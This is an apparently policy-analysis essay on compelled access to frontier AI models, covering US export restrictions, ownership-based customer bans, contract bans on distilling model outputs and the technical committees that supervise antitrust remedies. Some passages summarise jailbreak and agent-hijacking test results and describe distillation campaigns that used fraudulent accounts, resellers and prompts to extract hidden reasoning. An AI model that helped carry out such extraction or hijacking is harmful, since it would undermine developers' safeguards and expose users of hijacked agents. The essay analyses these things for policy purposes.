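Other proposals would restrict dangerous models regardless of who uses them. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The judge would have to find an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House, would let the government itself halt a dangerous model. Anthropic's thresholds serve its own interests, but a court order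 would at least give a foreign competition authority a public document to examine, whereas BIS sent its June order as a private letter.

### Bans based on ownership

Developers also turn away foreign customers on their own initiative. Anthropic already refused to serve China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, wherever the customers themselves operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to develop competing models.

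This ban could exclude large European businesses. Volvo Cars is a Swedish company with factories and engineers in Sweden, but the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. An equal-access duty in EU law would protect Volvo like any other customer, unless the developer could justify refusing it access.

A majority-ownership test is hard to defend as a measure of danger. A Chinese shareholder with 51% of a carmaker may have no interest in its AI account, while one with 20% and a veto over the budget may get whatever it asks for. The test also doesn't cover a company's security or its planned use of the model. But it is easy to apply, and using the same line for every applicant leaves a developer less room for favouritism than case-by-case judgment.

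### A duty in one country and a prohibition in another

American remedies avoid the conflict by writing exceptions into the duty. The Google judgment and Ramzanali and Rajan's sample bill have exceptions for national security, and the Microsoft decree had an exception for lawful government orders. This is simple because the duty and the prohibition are both in one country's law.

European exceptions to competition duties are poorly suited to American prohibitions on supply. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted that competition law does not hold a company responsible for conduct that national legislation leaves it no freedom to avoid. The case concerned French law, and it is uncertain whether an American order would count. A developer could instead argue that the order is an objective justification for refusing supply. The Digital Markets Act allows exemptions from a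 duty on grounds of public security, but the European Commission decides whether to grant them. The UK's Competition Act 1998 excuses conduct that a legal requirement compels, but requirements of American law do not qualify.

The EU has also occasionally resisted US sanctions. A 1996 regulation forbids European companies, including the European subsidiaries of American companies, to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the Court of Justice held that an Iranian bank could rely on the regulation against a German telephone company that had ended the bank's contracts, though a court must also consider whether the company would suffer disproportionate losses. The EU could extend the regulation to cover American controls on AI, which would make the conflict between EU and US law explicit but wouldn't resolve it.

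If a European access duty conflicted with American export law, a developer would probably follow American law. Wilfully breaking American export law can lead to 20 years in prison, while the European Commission can impose heavy fines but cannot imprison anyone. A European duty will therefore help foreign customers only where American law allows the developer to serve them.

A European equal-access order should state openly when the duty to supply is suspended. It could suspend the duty while a binding written ban forbids supply, but only for the models and customers that the ban names. The developer would have to show the ban to the authority in confidence, apply for a licence if one is available, and keep supplying its best unrestricted model. In June, that model would have been Claude Opus 4.8.

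It is harder to write an exception for informal government pressure. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. No law had forbidden wider sales, so an exception for legal prohibitions would not have protected OpenAI from a European claim. But Kessler told Congress that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. A request backed by that warning is close to an order. The authority could excuse such delays for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, since the process lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. To delay access any longer, the developer would need a binding order from the government.

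Another risk is that companies will seek prohibitions for commercial reasons. A developer that doesn't want to serve a foreign competitor could encourage Washington to forbid it from doing so. A competitor could report a weakness in another firm's model and get it withdrawn. The June episode showed how much one company's report can damage another's sales, although Amazon is unlikely to have been trying to hurt Anthropic, since it is a major investor and sells Claude through its cloud.

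### What allies said about being left out

The approvals of 26 June went to American institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials and other allies complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Neither article names the officials or measures the loss, so they are better evidence of allies' resentment than of harm to them.

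Semafor reports that US officials thought Mythos had reached foreign partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Telecommunications companies have good reason to use such a model for defence, but it would be dangerous for an attacker to obtain it from one. Still, excluding every foreign organisation because of one doubtful partner was crude, since checking each partner's owners and systems would have left most allied defenders with access.

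Hyperdimensional makes a commercial argument in the allies' favour. Developers usually want to sell to foreigners because they earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release and have planned their data centres for customers around the world. A competition duty can do little for an ally if the government is blocking a sale that the developer wants to make.

### Published weights and Chinese models

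A mandate to publish weights would defeat export limits. Anyone in any country could download the weights, and American export controls would no longer apply to them once they were published. The competition authority would therefore need to consult the export authority before ordering publication. If the two belong to different governments, the competition authority might order the release of weights that the developer's own government wanted to keep in the country.

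Supporters of American open weights reply that foreign users will not wait, because they already have Chinese models. Those models account for 41% of Hugging Face downloads, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The Manhattan Institute reports that developers have published 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight series, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. It also reports that Chinese developers' models handled more than 45% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter by April 2026.

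None of these figures measures a share of the whole market. One person's software can download the same model many times, and OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices. Open-weight models' share of spending is far smaller. The June suspension did not cause these figures, because all three date from before it, and the diffusion rule did not cause them either, because it never applied to published models. The Chinese models' low prices are a better explanation.

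The argument raises a real security problem. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on the American ones. The jailbreak result matters little for a determined criminal, who can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, but the hijacking result matters a great deal for an ordinary company abroad that builds its customer service on such an agent.

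That company does not need Mythos. In the same study, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. American developers could therefore offer foreign users a safer alternative by publishing models without unusual hazardous capabilities, while the government kept limits on the few models that have them. A mandate to publish the strongest models would give foreign companies more capability than most of them need, and foreign intelligence services would get it too.

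### A European applicant with a Chinese shareholder

Suppose a German company makes software for designing factory machines. A Chinese manufacturer owns 25% of it and appoints one of its eight directors. The company asks for API access to an American developer's best model under a European competition order. The table applies the tests to this company, including two that are no longer in force.

| Test | Likely result |
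|---|---|
| EU competition law | Protected, unless the developer can justify a refusal |
| Anthropic's ownership ban | Admitted, since 25% is not a majority |
| Diffusion rule (repealed) | Favourable treatment even for weights, because the company is German and has no Chinese parent |
| Order of June 2026 (withdrawn) | Refused, like every other foreign company |
| BIS chip rule of November 2026 | Does not cover API access, but a supplier of chips to the company would have to examine the 25% stake |
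| National-security test like the one for Google's rivals | Uncertain, because American enforcers would judge the risk |

Indirect ownership could change the second result. Suppose a Dutch fund owns another 30% of the German company, and the Chinese manufacturer owns 60% of the fund. Multiplying the stakes gives the manufacturer 25% + 0.6 × 30%, or 43%. If the developer instead counts the whole stake of any fund the manufacturer controls, the total is 25% + 30%, or 55%, and the company is banned. An order should specify which method applies, or the developer can choose the one that excludes a competitor.

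With no prohibition in force, the authority should grant API access on conditions that keep the model from the shareholder. The Chinese director would get no account and would not see the company's requests or the model's answers. The company would also have to identify which of its programs call the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign staff can reach a restricted model through internal tools or automated agents that pass on their requests. If the shareholder has a factory in Shenzhen that uses the German company's software, requests from that factory could reach the American model. The German company might have to send those requests to a different model.

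If Washington then restricted the model, the developer would suspend access to it and offer an older one. The German company's product would lose some quality but keep running. A request for weights should fail unless the American export authority has approved it, even if the company proves that the API is inadequate. A later prohibition could end the company's right to use the weights, but it could not retrieve a copy already in Shenzhen.

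## Contract bans on using outputs to train competing models

The German company might pass every ownership test, receive only API access, and still train its own model on the answers. The leading American developers forbid this by contract. An authority that orders a developer to serve rivals must therefore decide whether those rivals have to accept the ban.

### What the clauses cover

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain the broadest clause. Customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing model. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers forbids using outputs to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products and services. A company may therefore sell a rival coding tool that runs on GPT, but may not train the tool's own model on GPT's answers. The agreement makes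 exceptions for training models that sort or classify data, if customers keep those models in-house, and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users of ChatGPT, contain the same ban without the exceptions.

Google has narrowed its clause. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from developing any "machine learning models or related technology", which would have included a florist's program for forecasting demand for roses. A 2025 copy of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bans only "models that compete with the Services".

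Open-weight licences differ in how they restrict the use of outputs. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences forbid using "the response outputs" to train any other AI model, competing or not. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed such training if the developer of the new model credits Llama. Meta published a newer model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026), which does not restrict outputs.

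The table applies the clauses to four things a customer might do. Where the wording is ambiguous, the entry gives the more natural reading.

| Customer's plan | Anthropic | OpenAI (business) | Google (Gemini API) | Meta (Llama 3.1 and later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a rival coding tool without training a model | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Train a general chatbot on the answers and sell it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with credit |
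| Train an in-house program to sort emails | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Compare the answers with its own chatbot's and fix the chatbot's weak points | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Probably forbidden | Allowed with credit |

### Why the ban matters to proliferation

Distillation gives a rival less than a licence for the weights would. The rival still needs a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it, and the result is usually weaker than the original. But the rival holds the new model's weights, so the original developer cannot control their use.

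The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Training on a model's answers does not reproduce the filters that run outside that model. If the rival collects answers only to harmless questions, its training data will contain few refusals, and it will have to train its model to refuse separately. The filters still offer some protection, because answers that the developer blocked cannot become training data. A rival using the ordinary tier of Claude would get little direct instruction in hacking but a great deal in programming, and the two skills overlap.

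If an API mandate struck out the ban, rivals would have a legal right to train competing models on the developer's outputs, which is more than API access but less than a licence to the model itself. Rivals that publish their weights would then pass on what they gained to everyone else.

### The evidence of large-scale distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures come from Anthropic's own logs, and no outsider seems to have published a check of them. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer might reach in a month, so a per-account limit would have caught little.

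On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reached the models partly through "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that hide where a request comes from. ITmedia's *「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態* adds that the companies registered many accounts with invented details. They also asked models to write out reasoning that developers normally hide, because it teaches another model how to solve a problem as well as the answer.

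Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but three of them (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out later, in August and September 2025. At least eight of the 12 did not exist when DeepSeek first published R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models later that year, which may explain the list, but the advisory's dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under Apache 2.0, so training on its outputs would not have broken a ban.

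The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June suspension, Fable was on sale for only about 18 days before K3's launch on 16 July. That is long enough to collect answers for a last round of fine-tuning, but hardly long enough to collect data for any earlier stage of training.

The agencies say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Five billion tokens at an assumed $15 per million would have cost DeepSeek $75,000, or about 1% of the published figure. The criticism makes sense only if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself.

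The campaigns could still be real despite these errors. But the agencies infer from their scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work, and scale alone cannot establish that. To measure the benefit, someone would have to train the same model with and without the extracted answers and compare the results. The agencies may also have relied on the developers' logs, in which case the advisory does not independently confirm Anthropic's account. The developers have an interest in the outcome. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation.

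The evidence about an American company comes from Elon Musk, who admitted under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs. He had no reason to invent a breach by his own company, so his testimony needs less checking than a competitor's accusation, though it does not establish how much xAI's models improved.

A contract did not stop any of these companies. The Chinese ones were already breaking rules on where customers may be located, and another clause will not deter a firm that registers under a false name. The ban mainly restrains companies with a known address, investors and something to lose, which are also the companies that would qualify for access under a mandate.

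### Restraint on customers or protection of investment

A shop that has used GPT to answer its customers for two years may hold a million good answers. It could use them to train a small open-weight model and stop paying OpenAI for most of the work. Whether that model "competes" with OpenAI's services is arguable, but a cautious lawyer would advise against training it. The exception for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models gives the shop a further reason to stay, because it can train on its answers as long as it remains a customer. The clause may harm competition more by keeping existing customers from switching to cheaper models than by hindering new laboratories.

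Nearly every leading supplier imposes similar clauses on entrants. According to Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 95% of business spending on model APIs. A new laboratory can still learn from open-weight models with permissive licences. If the US agencies are right, some of those models were trained on outputs that Chinese companies took from Claude and GPT, so an American start-up can legally use them to gain capabilities that its contract bars it from copying directly.

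Read literally, Anthropic's standard terms also prohibit some ordinary testing, because a developer that compares its model with Claude and fixes the weaknesses it finds has used Claude to build a competing product. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI in 2025, it promised to keep access open for benchmarking, but its standard terms contain no such exception.

The defence of these bans is that nobody will pay for training if competitors can copy the result cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $500 million on a model and a rival gets most of its ability for $20 million by distillation. The rival can charge less because it has less to recover, and the developer's investors may refuse to fund the next model. A ban on training with outputs still lets the rival build its own model from other data, so it restrains competition much less than a promise not to compete at all.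 OpenAI and Anthropic also accept a similar limit in their business contracts. Anthropic may not train on customers' content, and OpenAI may do so only with the customer's consent. Individual ChatGPT users have less protection, because OpenAI may train on their conversations unless they opt out.

The free-riding defence is a poor fit for Anthropic's ban on competing products, because a company that builds a coding tool on Claude pays for every request and copies nothing.

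Here too, industry opinion follows commercial interests. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company publishes open models, called in August 2026 for changes to the rules on distillation, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push*.

### How American and European law would treat the clauses

An American court would probably judge such a clause by the rule of reason, the test for most agreements under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiff must first show that the clause substantially harms competition in a defined market. The developer can then offer a legitimate purpose for the clause, and the plaintiff can answer that a milder restriction would achieve it. Google narrowed its ban from all machine learning models to competing ones, which would help a plaintiff at that last step because it suggests that a narrower clause is workable.

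State law also matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law for their American customers. California has an unusually strict statute against contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful business. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that agreements between businesses get a rule-of-reason test under that statute too, so the clauses are not automatically void.

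Older software cases support both sides. In *Lasercomb* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to let Lasercomb enforce its copyright because its licence forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2017), the same court upheld an award of about $79 million against a firm that had breached its licence by using SAS's software to build a competing program. A narrow ban on training looks more like SAS's clause, which restricted how customers used its own product, than Lasercomb's, which barred them from developing competing software by any means.

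The SAS dispute came out differently in Europe, where the Court of Justice held in 2012 that a contract cannot stop someone with a licensed copy of a program from studying how it works. An API customer never receives a copy of the model, so the ruling may not help a customer who distills it.

Under European competition law, an authority would first consider market power. Agreements between suppliers and customers are usually exempt from Article 101, the EU's ban on restrictive agreements, if neither side has more than 30% of its market. If Menlo's American figures held in Europe, Google would qualify, while OpenAI would be slightly above the threshold and Anthropic far above it. The exemption also excludes duties not to compete that are indefinite or last longer than five years. The AI clauses have no end date, though this objection might not apply if the customer can leave at any time. Above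 30%, an authority would weigh the effects of the particular clause, including the combined effect of similar clauses across the market. Developers could cite *Pronuptia* (1986), which let a franchisor restrict its shops so that its know-how did not help competitors. A dominant developer would also have to comply with Article 102, under which unfair contract terms can be an abuse.

A business customer may also be able to challenge a ban under unfair-terms law. The EU's Data Act makes certain unfair terms about data unenforceable when one company imposes them on another. It presumes that a term is unfair if it prevents a business from making adequate use of data that the business provided or generated under the contract. A toolmaker could argue that the model answers it has stored are such data. No ruling has settled whether the act covers model outputs.

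No court or competition authority appears to have decided whether an AI developer may ban customers from using its models' outputs to train competing models. As of late 2024, developers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Arbitration may keep the question undecided, because Anthropic and OpenAI send most contract disputes to private arbitrators, whose decisions set no binding precedent and often stay confidential.

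### Whether the ban can be enforced

*The Mirage* argues that the clauses are legally weak because copyright mostly does not protect weights or outputs. If so, it is unclear what the developer is licensing. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts that recreate copyright where Congress did not grant it. In 2024, for example, a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against a company that copied public posts. But in *ProCD* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, although nobody owned a copyright in them. *The Mirage* expects courts to be even less willing to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful uses.

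OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in an output to the customer who requested it. Each can hold that customer to the ban on training competing models, but a third party who finds the outputs on a public website has not agreed to it.

Anthropic may also recover little in damages, because its standard terms exclude lost profits and limit either side's damages to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer spent $200,000 on Claude and used the answers to train a model worth $50 million, Anthropic could apparently recover at most $200,000, although it could also seek an injunction. OpenAI's agreement lets it claim lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions on use, and removes the cap on damages for wilful misconduct. For both companies, closing the account is quicker than suing, but an access mandate would limit their power to do so.

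### Drafting the clause for a mandate

The EU's Data Act requires the maker of a connected product, such as a tractor, to share the data the product generates with its owner and with repair firms the owner chooses. These recipients may use the data to offer competing repairs but not to develop a competing tractor. An AI mandate could similarly drop any ban on building competing products while keeping some limit on training competing models.

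If the ban on training stayed fully in place, toolmakers could still build on the newest model and compete with the developer's own applications, but a rival laboratory would gain hardly anything. Honest recipients would not use outputs to pass on the model's capabilities, though dishonest ones would continue to train on outputs as they do now. The clause should still permit benchmarking, safety testing and small in-house models, since otherwise the developer could threaten to enforce it against almost any customer that employs engineers.

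A ban limited to hazardous domains would leave a laboratory much more to train on. It could use Claude's answers about contracts, medicine or ordinary programming, but not those about hacking, pathogens or chemical weapons. In the ordinary tier, the limited ban would change little, because filters already block most of the forbidden material, and the laboratory's model could still gain programming skill that helps with hacking. The ban would be far more useful in the restricted tiers, and should bind every recipient there, because a security firm receives exactly the answers that an attacker would want to train on.

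A time limit on the ban is better suited to customers who want to stop depending on the developer. The ban could lapse a year after the developer released the model that gave the answers. Open-weight models that trail by four to seven months would usually have caught up by then, so training on the answers would add little to the capabilities already freely available. A shop with a million stored replies could still train its own model on them, though year-old answers would be of little use to a laboratory trying to reach the frontier. The time limit should not apply to restricted tiers, because a model like Mythos Preview may keep its lead in hacking for longer.

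Volume limits and logging would be a poor replacement for the ban when customers are large. Suppose a coding tool built on Claude has 100,000 users who each use a million tokens a day, or 100 billion in all. Five billion tokens, enough for a substantial distillation campaign, would be 5% of one day's traffic. The company behind the tool wouldn't need to send unusual requests, because its users' normal questions and Claude's answers are excellent training data. A limit low enough to prevent distillation would put the tool out of business. Volume limits make more sense for new or unverified accounts, with higher limits for firms whose identity the AI developer has checked.

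Logs help if someone looks for the right signs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several that the agencies recommend watching for, including nonstop use, new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum, and groups of accounts that behave alike. These signs would reveal a pool of false accounts but not a toolmaker that saves its ordinary traffic, which only an independent expert with access to the recipient's training records could detect.

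The agencies also advise developers to respond to suspected distillers by quietly altering answers, limiting the depth of reasoning or switching to a weaker model. A developer under a duty to serve rivals equally could use the same methods to ruin a competitor's product, and the competitor might never learn why its tool had become worse. The order should therefore require written reasons for such measures within days, as it would for a suspension of service. It should also limit two powers in the ordinary contract, because striking out the ban would achieve little if either survived unchanged. Anthropic may end service for any reason with 30 days' notice, and may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is building a competing product.

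A mandate could instead let the recipient train on outputs if it has the new model tested for hazardous capabilities before selling it and does not publish the weights without the authority's approval. This would give a rival laboratory a real head start and still let the authority prevent the easiest form of spread. But these conditions would bind only the recipient and would have to last as long as the model was dangerous. A recipient that went bankrupt or moved abroad might ignore them, and thieves could steal the new weights just as they could the old ones. It is therefore safer to offer this option only for models that have passed the hazard review required before weights are released, and to keep the ban on training for the rest.

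## Supervising compelled access: trustees and technical committees

Once a court has decided what a developer must share, with whom and on what terms, someone has to check that both sides comply. A judge usually can't tell whether a service is slow by accident or on purpose, so courts and competition authorities have appointed engineers to find out. They have done this for Microsoft's protocols and Google's search data, but apparently never for an AI model.

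### The Microsoft committee in the United States

The 2002 decree required Microsoft to license its communication protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange messages with Microsoft's server software, so that rivals' servers could work with Windows too. The U.S. Department of Justice promised three full-time, independent monitors on Microsoft's premises, who became known as the Technical Committee. The government and Microsoft each chose one member, and those two chose the third. Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*, a list of documents, dates the third nomination to January 2003, two months after the judgment, and records that Microsoft changed its licensing programme in April and August of that year.

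The committee could interview employees, read source code and test products. In *Designing the Technical Committee*, a guide for the experts who now supervise Google, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider the committee a success and credit it with turning the decree's broad wording into targets that an engineer could measure. Two of the guide's contributors work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which would benefit from strict supervision of Google.

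The protocol programme went badly for years. Licensees needed a written description of each protocol, and Microsoft's descriptions had so many gaps that it agreed in May 2006 to extend the decree and began rewriting them. Around the time of Windows 7, the rewritten set ran to more than 30,000 pages and still contained 1,716 known problems, including 233 that the committee had ranked as most serious. More than 400 Microsoft employees worked on the documentation, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft antitrust deal set to expire* (2011).

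The 2006 agreement extended the licensing duty from November 2007 to November 2009 and let the U.S. Department of Justice request up to three more years, which Microsoft promised not to oppose. Some other provisions lapsed in November 2007, as Visual Studio Magazine's *The Microsoft Consent Decree Expires* (2011) notes, but the licensing duty lasted until 12 May 2011, eight and a half years after the start of a five-year decree. In its final report to the court, the Department was still describing work to improve the documents.

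In *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), the Justice Department credited the case with making the market fairer and more open. The department was judging its own work, and smartphones and web services had also weakened Microsoft in those years.

According to CRN's *Highlights From The Microsoft-DOJ Ruling*, nine states that had refused to settle got a parallel judgment with no committee, which left the monitoring to the states themselves. One group of them, led by California, evidently needed technical help and hired its own expert, Craig Hunt. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that he reviewed the rewritten documents alongside the committee.

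The committee was good at finding errors but could not make Microsoft correct them faster. The decree also barred the committee's findings from use as evidence in court. The main consequence of delay was that Microsoft had to license its Windows protocols for longer, which helped licensees because the protocols stay in use for many years. A longer duty to share would do little for a toolmaker that had lost access to an AI model during the few months when the model was ahead of its competitors.

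### The monitoring trustee in Europe

In March 2004, the European Commission fined Microsoft more than €497 million and ordered it to disclose similar information to makers of rival server software. It also told Microsoft to propose a monitoring trustee, an independent person who checks a firm's compliance with a competition order and reports to the authority. The Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, in October 2005. He reported that programmers could not build working software from Microsoft's documents.

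In July 2006, the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million for the incomplete documents, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days. The next dispute was about price. Microsoft had asked licensees for 2.98% of their product revenue for the secret information and 3.87% for a patent licence. In October 2007, 43 months after the 2004 decision, it complied by agreeing to provide the information for a single payment of €10,000. The Commission fined it another €899 million for the earlier prices, which an EU court reduced to €860 million in 2012. Including the fine in the 2004 decision, Microsoft's fines came to about €1.64 billion.

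By the time Microsoft cut its price, the trustee had lost his legal basis. On 17 September 2007, the Court of First Instance (2007) upheld the rest of the decision but annulled the parts about the trustee. European Audiovisual Observatory's *Court of First Instance* explains that the trustee was to have access to Microsoft's documents, employees, premises and source code independently of the Commission. The court objected for two reasons:

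1. The Commission had handed an outsider powers of investigation that the law gave to the Commission alone.
2. It had no authority to make Microsoft pay all the trustee's costs, as SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission* also reports.

The court did not object to expert help in general. The European Commission, in a later decision, quoted the court's distinction between this trustee and an expert the Commission hires to advise its own investigation. In 2009, the Commission replaced the full-time trustee with technical consultants, whom it used as needed.

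A European authority that wants an independent supervisor for AI models therefore needs either legislation or the developer's consent. The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts and auditors to help monitor a platform. France has relied on consent. Google offered promises to news publishers, and the French competition authority made them binding, with a trustee to check them. In 2024 the authority fined Google €250 million for breaches that included failing to cooperate with the trustee, as Arnao and colleagues recount.

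### The Google committee

The 2025 judgment on Google's search monopoly created a five-member technical committee. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each chose one member, and those three choose the other two. The department picked Tammy Savage, a former general manager at Microsoft, as chair. The states picked Gerry Campbell, who has long worked in search, and Google picked John Abowd, a Cornell professor and former chief scientist of the US Census Bureau. Courthouse News reports who chose whom, and *DOJ names technical committee for Google search remedy* (Drecksler, 2026) gives their backgrounds.

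The committee may interview Google's staff, copy documents, enter buildings, use any system that employees can use, and study source code and algorithms. It recommends security standards for the companies that receive data, audits those companies, advises on privacy safeguards, helps draft the licences and investigates complaints. It can keep a complainant's name secret. Unlike the Microsoft committee's findings, its reports can serve as evidence when the plaintiffs ask the court to enforce the judgment.

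The committee cannot order Google to do anything. The judge decides how often Google must share user data and how quickly rivals must reduce their use of Google's search results. He also settles disputes about what the judgment means, and he can remove committee members, punish violations, and change or extend the judgment. If evidence of a violation emerges within four years after the judgment expires, the plaintiffs can ask him to reimpose it for at least four more years.

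Mehta left out the Microsoft decree's protection against retaliation. He rejected rules against retaliation and circumvention as too vague, in a part of his opinion that Picker (2025) reproduces in *Antitrust*. An AI order would need a precise rule against retaliation, because a toolmaker that complains about its supplier still depends on that supplier every day. The order could bar the developer from cutting a complainant's usage limits or priority while a complaint is open, unless the supervisor agrees or there is an emergency.

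Setting up the committee has been slow. Mehta entered the judgment on 5 December 2025 and appointed the first three members on 21 January. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), they were not fully engaged until 30 March, 115 days after the judgment, and spent the next five weeks mainly on finding the other two members and setting up the committee. May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that on 23 June Mehta said Google deserved more information about the committee and predicted that future disputes would end "very quickly". But by the end of October he was complaining about delays. The committee's advice on how AI companies could use Google's search results, which Koenig reported in November, came ten months after the first appointments.

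Supervision began the same way in a second case against Google. In September 2026, a federal judge in Virginia ordered a monitor and a technical committee to supervise Google's advertising technology for six years (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026). A month later, the two sides were arguing about who would do the monitoring (Koenig, *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*, 2026). A supervisor for AI models should exist before the first order, because a developer can replace its best model in the time these committees took to hire their staff.

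### Testing for equal service

The Google judgment requires speed and reliability "functionally equivalent" to what Google gives its other customers for search results, not to what it gives its own search page. An AI mandate that copied this wording would let a developer give every outside toolmaker the same slow service while keeping faster service for itself.

Arnao and colleagues want a stricter test for the ads Google supplies to rivals. They would compare the delivery times of these ads and the ads on Google's own results page, using matched queries over a set period instead of a single snapshot. The same method suits AI models. A tester could use the developer's own coding tool, record the requests it sends to the model, and send identical requests through a rival's account at the same hour.

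| What must be equal | How to check | How a developer could hide a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Compare the weights files on both sets of servers, then run the same tasks | Give rivals a compressed copy, or send their hard requests to a smaller model |
| Speed | Measure the delay before the first word and the rate after it | Put rivals last in the queue only at busy hours |
| Usage limits | Compare the number and length of requests allowed | Grant quiet exceptions to in-house teams |
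| Refusals | Send the same harmless but sensitive requests from both sides | Set filters more strictly for rivals' accounts |

Compression is a particular risk because storing each weight with fewer digits makes a model cheaper for the developer to run but sometimes slightly worse. A tester who can reach the servers can detect it by checking the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.

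Without access to the servers, the tester has to infer any difference from test results. Suppose the developer's own tool completes 60% of a set of coding tasks. If the rival's version completes only 50%, running about 400 tasks on each side gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rival's version completes 57%, the tester needs about 4,200 tasks on each side for the same chance. At $2 a task, the larger test would cost about $17,000, which is affordable even if repeated every month.

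A developer could also recognise the tester's account and give it better service. The tests should therefore run through rivals' ordinary accounts, mixed with real traffic, and an engineer should check the source code for rules that single out particular customers.

The Google committee reports every three months at first and every six months later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November, so a quarterly report might describe a model that was no longer on sale. In July 2026, the judge in Epic's case about Google's app store asked for monthly reports, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. An AI supervisor would do better to time its reviews to model releases. The developer could give the supervisor each new model two weeks before launch, with a list of the products that will use it, and the tester could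 repeat the equal-service checks in the first week of sales.

Rules written for one generation of products may also fail to cover the next. Digiday's *Google's ad tech remedies decoded* quotes Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant, who expects Google to attach conditions and audits to access, and to accept narrow bans on old forms of favouritism while inventing new ones. An AI order could reduce that risk by requiring equal results on the tests instead of listing banned practices.

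### Ruling on a safety refusal within days

Suppose a small company sells a program that scans software for flaws, and the program runs on a model whose developer sells a competing scanner. The developer launches a better model and immediately uses it in its own scanner, but refuses to give the small company access, saying that the company's customers might use the model for attacks. The company complains on launch day.

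The table compares a procedure modelled on the Google judgment with a faster one. In the first, only the developer's 30 days to answer come from the judgment. The other periods are assumptions, because the judgment sets no deadline for the committee's investigation or for the court.

| Step | Modelled on the Google judgment | Fast procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer gives its reasons | Day 30 | Day 2 |
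| Supervisor sees logs and safety evidence | Days 30 to 90 | Day 3 |
| Security experts give an opinion | No such step | Day 6 |
| Enforcers decide whether to go to court | Day 110 | Not needed |
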